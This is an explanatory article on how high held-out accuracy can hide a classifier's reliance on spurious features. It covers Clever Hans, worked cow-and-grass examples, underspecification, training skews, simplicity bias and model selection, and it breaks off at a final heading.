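# How high accuracy scores hide a model's reliance on irrelevant features

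## What is a spurious feature, and what does an accuracy score measure?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. A spurious feature is a property that tends to appear with the right answer in those examples but has no dependable connection to the task, such as the grass in photographs of cows. A model that relies on such a property can score very well on its usual test and then fail when conditions change. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and many also call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

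### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who showed him daily, free of charge. Visitors asked questions in German and Hans tapped out the answers with his forefoot. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911; German original 1907), reports that the horse appeared able to add two fifths and a half (tapping nine, then ten, for nine tenths), give the factors of 28, tell the time, spell, and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14, and the zoologist Möbius declared in a newspaper that he could count. Another zoologist, Schillings, arrived as a sceptic but got correct answers even when von Osten was away, and was soon bringing new guests every day.

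Those who doubted Hans mostly suspected fraud. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, observed von Osten at work. One man watched von Osten's head, another his right hand, and so on. They saw no signal and signed a statement that ruled out tricks. The statement left open whether the horse could think, but many people took it as confirmation that he could.

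Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran his own tests that October and November. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. In one series he showed Hans numerals on cards that no person present could see, then repeated the question after the questioner had seen the card. He alternated the two procedures so that the horse's fatigue or mood could not explain the difference in results.

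| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

To test whether Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. The questioner stood where the horse could hear but not see him, asked for a number, then stepped forward and asked again. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he did not. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made it look as if Hans did not need to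 see anyone.

Hans relied on seeing the questioner's head move. After asking for a number, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner unconsciously raised his head with a tiny jerk, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movement on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Hans also tapped 14 for the sum of 3 and 4 when Pfungst held still until that count. Twenty-six trials of this kind came out the same way.

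More correct answers in the courtyard could not have shown whether the horse was adding or reading the questioner's head movements. At an ordinary exhibition the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so either kind of horse would have tapped the same numbers. If either would be right nine times in ten, each further correct answer is equally likely under both explanations and leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many the audience has seen. A single afternoon of trials in which the two explanations predicted different taps provided more evidence than months of exhibitions, because only such trials can change the odds.

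### How developers train and score a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cow" and "no cow". Developers collect photographs, and people label them. The model turns the pixels of each photograph into a number between 0 and 1, which at first is more or less random. A training procedure compares these numbers with the labels and adjusts the model's internal settings, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the numbers match the labels well, but nothing in the procedure indicates which part of a photograph is the reason for its label.

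A model with enough parameters could memorise its training photographs, so developers keep some of the labelled data back and test the model on that. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on this reserved part. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting the data at random, so that both parts come from the same source under the same conditions. Test data that match the training data in this way are called in-distribution, while data from a different source or different conditions are called out-of-distribution.

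Suppose the developers hold back 1,000 photographs, 500 with a cow and 500 without. Cows mostly stand on pasture, so 475 of the cow photographs show grass, but only 25 of the others do. A classifier that detects only grass outputs 0.95 for "cow" when a photograph shows grass and 0.05 when it doesn't. It classifies 950 of the photographs correctly, so its accuracy is 95%.

Researchers often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, here a photograph with a cow, above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is useful because it does not depend on the cut-off between "cow" and "no cow". The grass detector's AUROC is also 0.95, if a tie counts as half.

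Confidence is the number a model attaches to a single answer, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. The grass detector attaches 95% confidence to each answer and is right 95% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and does well on every one of these measures, even though it has no way to recognise a cow.

The same thing happens with real data. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) deliberately added a cough, at a random moment, to every clip labeled "happy" in a set of emotional speech recordings. A model trained on four recording sessions and tested on a fifth had an AUROC for "happy" of 0.761 with the original clips and 0.943 with the coughs added. Anyone comparing the two scores without knowing about the coughs would have concluded that the second model was better at recognizing happiness.

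### Core features and spurious features

In the cow photographs, the animal's shape is a core feature, meaning a property of the input that is relevant to the answer for reasons that hold wherever the model will be used. Grass is a spurious feature. It points to the wrong answer in 50 of the 1,000 photographs, 25 of cows on beaches or roads and 25 of empty meadows. The grass detector gets all 50 of these conflicting cases wrong.

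A subgroup is a part of the test data that shares a property, such as hospital, age band or image background. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. The grass detector averages 95% over all the photographs but gets every cow away from pasture wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Two recent papers put the distinction between the features into symbols, and their definitions do not quite match. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and sets two conditions on the answer y. Written as probabilities, they are:

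- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core);
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core).

During training, the spurious feature gives information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but it adds none once the model is in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead compares how often each feature occurs with a given label. Among cows, the core feature occurs equally often in the training and test data, while how often the spurious feature occurs differs between the two.

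In a sharp photograph of a cow, the animal alone determines the label, so the grass adds no information, even in training. Grass is therefore not spurious under the 2026 definition, but it is under the 2025 definition if cows appear on grass less often in the test data. The 2025 paper focuses on cases like this, where the core feature is fully informative but harder to learn. Its definition seems more useful for images, because a model can rely on grass without needing it.

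On either definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where people will use the model. A program that only sorts one hiker's holiday photos from the Alps could keep detecting grass for years without much harm.

Real classifiers can fail to recognise cows in unusual places. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial image-labelling service gave to three photographs. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For the remaining photograph, also taken by the sea, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal".

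Three photographs are an anecdote, so the same researchers measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Background is probably not the whole explanation. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes much of the scenery, the error still rose from 8% to nearly 20%. Lighting, camera type and camera angle differ between locations as well. A fall in accuracy on out-of-distribution data shows that something the model relied on has changed, and it takes further work to find out what. (When a different institution or a different process has produced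 the new data, researchers speak of external validation.)

### The two halves of the problem

An accuracy score does not show which feature a model uses. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In all the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the held-out pictures, so accuracy on those pictures could not show which rule the network had learned.

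Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes the usual test on held-out data but fails on out-of-distribution data. A model that has merely memorised its training data fails even the usual test. The researchers concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging. In the star and moon pictures, shape is the right feature to use and position the wrong one only because people expect a classifier of stars and moons to go by shape.

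Their article dates from 2020, when models were far smaller, but *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) surveys later evidence and concludes that neither larger models nor self-supervised training (training on unlabelled data) removes the problem on its own. Choosing between candidate models by their scores on reserved data does not help either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the reserved data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high through model selection and final evaluation.

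A high score also gives the people who read it a reason not to ask which feature produced it. Hans's admirers had noticed that he did badly when the questioner did not know the answer, but they explained this by saying that the horse sensed the man's ignorance and lost respect for him. Those failures were the most informative trials before Pfungst arrived, and a long run of correct answers made them easy to dismiss. Geirhos and colleagues write that held-out accuracy can give "a false sense of security". Users who trust a model because of its high score may also follow its output when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance.

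*Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient by three of the 2020 article's authors, describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to classify breast cancer. One bird reached 85% accuracy, and the pooled answers of four birds reached 99%, which matched expert radiologists. The same score is no better evidence of a radiologist's method in a neural network than in the pigeons, but people readily assume that the network reached its answers roughly as a radiologist would.

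The essay also attributes the problem to how the field measures progress. Researchers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed combinations of task and dataset, and the field rewards a better score more than a better understanding of how the model got it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target.

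## Why does a high accuracy score not reveal a spurious feature?

Held-out accuracy is an average, and an average can be high when one part of it is very low. Divide the test data into subgroups that do not overlap, and let s be a subgroup's share of the data and a the model's accuracy on it. Then:

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

A subgroup with 5% of the test data can change the overall accuracy by at most five percentage points. Conflicting cases often form a small subgroup like this, because fewer examples break the pattern when a spurious feature is more strongly correlated with the label. As that correlation in the test data increases, failing on every conflicting case lowers overall accuracy by less.

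### A worked example

Suppose the cow photographs are blurred, so the animal alone is no longer enough to determine the label. The test set has 10,000 photographs, half of them with a cow. The core feature, a cow-shaped outline, matches the label in 85% of the photographs. In the other 15%, the blur hides a cow or makes a bush look like one. Grass, the spurious feature, matches the label in 95% of the photographs. The two features are independent given the label, so among photographs with a cow, a misleading outline is equally common on and off grass, and the same is true among photographs without one.

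| Which features point to the right answer | Photographs | Outline detector | Grass detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,075 | right | right |
| Grass only | 1,425 | wrong | right |
| Outline only | 425 | right | wrong |
| Neither | 75 | wrong | wrong |
| Overall accuracy | | 85% | 95% |

The grass detector is right on all 9,500 photographs in which grass agrees with the label (the aligned cases) and wrong on all 500 conflicting cases, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%. A classifier that was right on every conflicting case and on 94.7% of the aligned ones would also score 95%. Someone who knows only the score and the size of the conflicting subgroup therefore can't tell where accuracy on that subgroup falls between 0% and 100%.

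Even a real improvement is hard to see in the overall score. If a classifier got 100 of the 500 conflicting cases right instead of none, its accuracy would rise by one point. With a test set of 1,000 photographs, the margin of error around a score of 95% is about 1.4 points, which is larger than that gain.

If the test data contain no conflicting cases, that subgroup's share is zero and its accuracy has no effect on the overall score. Researchers then have to create such cases themselves. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) used an image generator to alter one property of a face at a time. Changing the eyebrows, the expression or the sunlight lowered a glasses detector's confidence and sometimes reversed its answer. They report finding spurious correlations that the usual accuracy measures had missed in highly accurate models.

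Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measure shortcut bias without using overall accuracy. They take pairs of examples that share one feature and differ in the other, and compare how often the model gives both examples the same answer with how often their labels match. Their theory assumes there is a core feature that always determines the label, so it fits sharp photographs better than blurred ones.

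### A model that uses both features

It might seem that a classifier could avoid the problem by using the outline as well as the grass. There is a known best way to combine independent sources of evidence, which *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits to Nitzan and Paroush. Each source gets a vote with the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of cases in which it is right. This quantity is called the log-odds. For the two features it comes to:

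- grass: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- outline: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

When the features disagree, the best rule follows the grass, so it gives the same answer as the grass detector on every photograph. It scores 95% and gets all 500 conflicting cases wrong. In the table, the features disagree in 1,850 photographs, and grass gives the right answer in 1,425 of them. Following the outline in those photographs instead would lose more than three correct answers for each one gained.

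The outline still affects the combined rule's confidence. When the features agree, their weights add up to 4.68, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. When they disagree, the weights differ by 1.21, which corresponds to 77%. This raises the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.98, so the combined rule scores better than the grass detector on that measure, even though both give the same answers.

All this depends on the spurious feature agreeing with the label more often than the core feature does. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses examples with and without this condition. In one, the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases and the spurious one in 75% or 80%, depending on the training set. The predictions of the rule that minimises the average error then follow the core feature, and the spurious one only changes their confidence.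 In the other, the core feature agrees in 75% of cases and the spurious one in 80% or 90%. The rule's predictions then follow the spurious feature, so if that feature later agrees with the label in only 10% of cases, 90% of the predictions are wrong.

The second example simplifies an experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network to separate handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other. After ordinary training, the network was about 87% accurate on the training images. On test images with the colours mostly reversed, its accuracy fell to about 17%. A rule based on colour alone would have scored 85% and 10%, so colour explains most of what the network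 did.

### Does confidence help?

The grass detector is perfectly calibrated, but calibration, like accuracy, is an average. The detector gives every answer 95% confidence, even though it is right on every aligned case and wrong on every conflicting one. A user therefore could not find its errors by checking only low-confidence answers.

The combined rule is more helpful in this respect. A user who checked all 1,850 answers with 77% confidence would catch 425 of the 500 errors and miss the 75 in which the outline is misleading too. This only works for a model that has learned the core feature alongside the spurious one, and only while conditions stay the same. Suppose the photographs now come from places where grass is as common behind cows as anywhere else, so that it agrees with the label half the time. The grass detector still attaches 95% confidence to each answer and is right in 50%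 of cases. The combined rule also drops to 50%, and its confidence becomes misleading:

| | Confidence | Correct at 95% agreement | Correct at 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and grass agree | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Outline and grass disagree | 77% | 77% | 15% |

Calibration on familiar data did not carry over to new data in a medical example either. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, and plotted confidence against accuracy for two of them. The two curves were nearly identical for each of the four camera types in the training data and clearly different for a fifth type absent from the training data. Two models are a small sample, but checking them on the familiar cameras would have given no reason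 to prefer one to the other.

### Is a useful correlation a fault?

An obvious objection is that there is no reason to give up the grass detector, since it makes 500 errors in 10,000 photographs and the outline detector makes 1,500.

If conditions do not change, the objection is right about the total number of errors. If q is the share of photographs in which grass agrees with the label, the grass detector's accuracy is q and the outline detector's is 85%. If q fell to 90%, the grass detector would still be more accurate, but below 85% it would be less accurate. Whether to rely on grass therefore depends on whether q will stay above 85% where people use the classifier, and we cannot determine that from held-out data from the original source.

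A high accuracy score sometimes fails to reveal a spurious feature because using the feature improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have drawn on information that was not in the photograph, in which case a classifier would have to use the ink to get the best possible score on such data. But the network was supposed to help with the diagnosis, when nobody would yet have marked the lesion.

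*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* provides a recent example. The task was to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values unevenly, without changing their order, does not affect which one wins. The researchers measured the predictions by R², roughly the share of the variation in the results that a model accounts for. A model with all the features scored 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching leaves unchanged scored 0.45 on both. The first model is the better choice if it will certainly be used only on the original kind of problem. Otherwise, the choice depends on how often the scale will change.

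The same researchers also tried computing the features from the ranks of the values. This method performed worst on the original problems for every set of algorithms they studied, but for the pair of algorithms that uses only the order of the values, it still had an R² of 0.66 after the stretching.

A detector that makes fewer errors in total can still be a bad choice if the same people get all of them. The outline detector is wrong on 15% of the aligned cases and 15% of the conflicting ones. The grass detector makes a third as many errors, but they are all on the conflicting cases. A farmer who keeps his cows on sand would get a wrong answer from the grass detector every time, while the outline detector would work as well for him as for anyone else.

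### Underspecification

In the example so far, the detector that relies on grass scores higher than the one that relies on the outline. Now suppose that the outline also agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs. Both detectors then score 95%, and so does every other way of deciding cases where the features disagree, including a coin toss. As with the stars and moons, we cannot distinguish these rules by their held-out accuracy.

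D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases like the surgical ink, in which the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. When that is the only problem, retraining a model the same way should reproduce the same defect, whereas models retrained with an underspecified procedure can behave differently from one another when conditions change.

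Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Yet under the standard equations, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. In the researchers' own simulations, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well differed by orders of magnitude at the peak.

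McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies learned from the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and the random starting parameters of the final layer. On ordinary held-out sentence pairs, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

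They then tested the copies for a known shortcut, answering "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied mostly in one of the test's six main categories, the one in which word overlap gives the wrong answer, and was fairly consistent in the other five. Even the best copy got about a third of the swapped pairs wrong, so retraining changed how much the copies relied on the shortcut but did not eliminate it in any of them.

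Later work found that the same 100 models fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that made some use of grammar and another that treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The groups occupy separate low-error regions of parameter space, which suggests two different solutions to the task rather than random variation around one.

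D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in several other fields. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so some changes to the pictures separate the copies far more than others. The copies' scores on the usual test did little to predict which would do best on the altered pictures.

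Another of their experiments measured reliance on a specific spurious feature, gender. Language models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences whose wording determined the answer regardless of gender. The researchers measured how much each model's answers shifted with the pronoun's gender, and how closely those shifts correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. Across 100 models with between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy on the ordinary test, this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Again, accuracy was hardly related to how strongly the models relied on gender.

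The models in these experiments are small by today's standards, but a recent experiment with a speech recogniser built on a language model had a similar result. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained the same model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, with identical starting parameters and a different seed each time. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from a different source. The run with the lowest error on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer choosing among the six by held-out error would have picked the run that did worst on the other source.

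The seed also affected how unequal the errors were between groups. In a third dataset, which labeled speakers by ethnicity, Black speakers had the highest error rate, and that rate varied by 4.68 points between runs. The usual margin of error for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Published comparisons normally report only this narrower range. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) reports that in medical imaging, variation between seeds means more evidence is needed to claim that one model is better than another.

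Ginjala and colleagues did not identify which property of the recordings the six models handled differently, so their experiment shows underspecification rather than dependence on a particular spurious feature. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Training for longer on the original 460 hours did not reduce it.

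## Why do training and model selection favour spurious features?

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, reduces a classifier's average error over all the training examples. A correct answer lowers that average by the same amount whether the classifier used the outline or the grass. For the blurred cow photographs, the rule with the lowest average error uses the grass, so training finds that rule.

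A classifier's reliance on the background is harder to explain when the photographs are sharp, because it could classify them all correctly by shape alone, while grass is misleading in 5% of cases. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on the background even in tasks this easy. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and traced the problem to two imbalances in the training data, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

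### The geometric skew

Let x be an outline score, positive for photographs with a cow and negative for the rest, and let s be +1 if the photograph has grass and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier computes wx + vs and answers "cow" if the result is positive. The weight v shows how much the classifier relies on grass.

Many pairs of weights classify every training photograph correctly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure of many small steps that each reduce the error, eventually approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance between the classifier's boundary and the nearest training example. Finding this boundary is the same as finding the smallest weights, measured by √(w² + v²), that give every training photograph a result of at least 1 on the correct side.

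Suppose the faintest cow on grass has an outline score of 0.5 and the faintest cow off grass scores 2. The photographs without cows are a mirror image of this. Such a gap is plausible because there are 19 times as many cows on grass as off it, and a larger group is more likely to include some very faint ones.

- With the outline alone, w has to be 2, so the weights have size 2.
- With both features, 0.5w + v = 1 and 2w − v = 1, which gives w = 0.8 and v = 0.6. These weights have size 1.

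Using the grass doubles the margin, so training moves towards that solution, which also classifies every training photograph correctly. But a cow on a beach with an outline score of 0.5 now scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier outputs "no cow", even though the outline alone would have been enough to recognise it.

The argument assumes that a larger group needs larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They suspect that more data brings in rarer and harder examples, but they take the pattern as given and do not explain it. From it they derive limits on v. Let k be the size of the weights that the conflicting cases alone would need, divided by the size that the whole training set would need, using only the core feature in both cases. Then, roughly:

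1 − 2√k ≤ v ≤ 1/k − 1

In the cow example, k is 0.5/2, or 0.25, and the limits are 0 and 3, a range too wide to be much use. The formula is more useful when k is close to 0 or 1. If conflicting cases are so rare that k is 0.01, v is at least 0.8, and if k is close to 1, v must be close to zero.

The same researchers found similar failures in neural networks, which are not linear. They added a coloured line to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The line's colour tended to match the class in training, and a network's accuracy fell by 10 points or more when the colours stopped matching. In another experiment, most of the training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points on test photographs that were all greenish. The researchers traced this to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference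 between two colour channels, which nobody could have found by looking at the pictures or by checking whether tint went with the label.

### The statistical skew

Now suppose every outline score is exactly +1 or −1, so no group contains fainter cows than another. The boundary with the largest margin then ignores grass. Gradient descent takes an extremely long time to reach that boundary, so in practice it still gives grass a substantial weight.

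Both weights start at zero, so every photograph has the same error at first. The first step changes each weight in proportion to how well its feature matches the label on average. The outline's average is 1. If grass agrees with the label in a share p of the photographs, its average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. When p is 95%, that average is 0.9, so after one step the weight on grass is 90% of the weight on the outline.

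Later steps correct this very slowly, because photographs that the classifier already gets right contribute less and less to the error. If the error on a photograph is e^(−m), where m is the classifier's result, counted as positive when correct, then the weight on grass settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 here. The weight on the outline keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the training time. It reaches ten times the weight on grass after between five and six million steps of size 1, and twenty times after about 14 trillion, so doubling the ratio roughly squares the training time. Until the ratio is high enough, the classifier will fail on some cows away from pasture whose outlines are fainter than those in the training data.

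Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a stronger spurious correlation makes the decline slower. To test it in neural networks without the geometric skew, they made two copies of each image, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. In a second training set, they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates do not move the nearest example, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the second set relied more on the spurious feature.

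The researchers also show that linear classifiers on tasks this easy do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent. They do not claim that this result covers real tasks. For instance, many weak cues can cause the same failure. If photographs contain enough background details that each match the label slightly more often than not, the sum of these details can separate all the training examples, leaving no conflicting cases to correct the classifier.

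### Simplicity bias

In these examples, the outline is as easy to use as the grass, because a single straight boundary can separate the classes using either one. But shape is usually harder to compute than colour, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify examples with it. A single cut separated the positive and negative examples on a simple feature, while on a complex one they alternated in five or seven bands. The researchers then shuffled the values of one kind of feature among the test examples, which removed its information about the label, and checked whether the networks' performance changed.

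When all the features determined the label perfectly, shuffling the simple one reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the complex ones had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

In a version with pictures, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit alone. One of these networks, when trained only on the vehicle photographs, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

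Another of their experiments shows that training can favour a simple feature even when using it lowers the score. The simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks scored about 95% on the test data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. The researchers had tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size and other training settings and kept the networks with the best held-out scores, so model selection did not solve the problem. They note that some other training procedure might solve it.

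These datasets are artificial, which limits what we can infer from them about photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had used such data because they lacked a rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than those used in practice. The claim that spurious features are usually the simple ones is also a hypothesis, and Shah and colleagues present it as one. It seems likely for grass or surgical ink, but less likely for a correlation between colour channels.

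The bias can fade during training. On coloured handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that a network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the reliance on colour, even though the noise was unrelated to the label. Using fewer examples per training step, which makes the steps more erratic, weakened that reliance. Their explanation assumes that the network has separate parts for the two features, which may not hold for other networks.

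Simplicity bias can also cause unequal errors without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it, even when the groups are the same size.

### A core feature can be learned and still be outweighed

A classifier that misidentifies cows on beaches may still have learned what a cow looks like. In a deep network, the last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested the earlier layers separately from the last. They trained networks in the ordinary way, kept everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small reserved dataset in which the spurious feature was no longer correlated with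 the label.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, most of them in front of a matching background. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 91.1% with a new last layer. The earlier layers must therefore have carried enough information to classify the bird, and the old last layer had given too much weight to the background. A method designed to protect the worst group reached 90.6% without a new last layer and 90% with one. Across six image and text datasets, such methods improved on ordinary training by no more than one or two points once every network had a new last layer.

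The networks in the Waterbirds test had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, so they may have already learned features useful for recognising birds. Izmailov and colleagues found that this earlier training strongly affected the quality of the features. This helps explain why their result differs from that of Shah and colleagues, who proved that in one kind of small network, trained from random starting parameters, the weights on the complex feature barely change, so the network never learns the feature it needs.

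Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that the shortcut is not located in the last layer, even though a new last layer repairs so much. They divided four image networks into six blocks each and trained some blocks on images with a spurious feature and others on images in which that feature carried no information. They then measured how much of the extra error on clean test images came from each part.

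| Earlier layers trained on | Last layer trained on | Share of the extra error that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the spurious correlation | Images with the spurious correlation | 100% |
| Images with the spurious correlation | Clean images | 12% to 33% |
| Clean images | Images with the spurious correlation | 0% to 18% |

These ranges cover three datasets and all four networks, at the strongest correlation tested. A last layer trained on clean images removed most of the extra error, which agrees with the Waterbirds result. But a last layer trained on the spurious correlation did little harm if the earlier layers had learned from clean images. In nine of the twelve combinations, it caused less than 1% of the extra error. The last layer can give too much weight to the background only if earlier layers have made the background easy to use. No single block accounted for the whole effect,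 and where the network encoded the spurious feature depended mainly on the dataset and the type of network.

### Choosing the model with the highest score

Developers usually train several models with different architectures, settings and random seeds, then keep the one with the highest held-out accuracy. Whether this selection helps or harms depends on whether the relevant or the spurious feature better predicts the labels in the held-out data.

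In the blurred photographs, the outline indicates the correct label in 85% of cases and the grass in 95%. The candidate models in this example differ only in how often they follow the grass when the two features indicate different labels.

| Disagreements in which the model follows grass | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on conflicting cases | Accuracy where grass agrees with the label half the time |
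|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| All | 95% | 0% | 50% |

Each additional point of held-out accuracy comes with a loss of 8.5 points on the conflicting cases. If a developer trains 20 candidates that fall at random between the first row and the last, the one with the highest held-out score will on average follow the grass in about 95% of disagreements. It will score about 94.5% on the held-out data and 4% on the conflicting cases. A candidate picked at random would average 90% and 42.5%, so choosing the highest score gives the farmer who keeps his cows on sand a much worse model.

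With sharp photographs, selection favours the outline instead. A model that always follows the outline scores 100% and beats every model that sometimes follows the grass. But this requires at least one candidate that has learned to always follow the outline, and in the experiment by Shah and colleagues none had. When the two features are equally accurate, chance determines which one the selected model uses.

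There is some evidence that the favourable case is common, and that selecting for accuracy on natural images tends to select for better core features. Izmailov and colleagues compared networks of many designs and found that worst-group accuracy after receiving a new last layer rose roughly linearly with in-distribution accuracy. But this result applies to networks with a new last layer. A developer who picks the most accurate network and keeps its original last layer may have a model that represents birds very well but still classifies many of them by the background.

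### How far does Goodhart's law apply?

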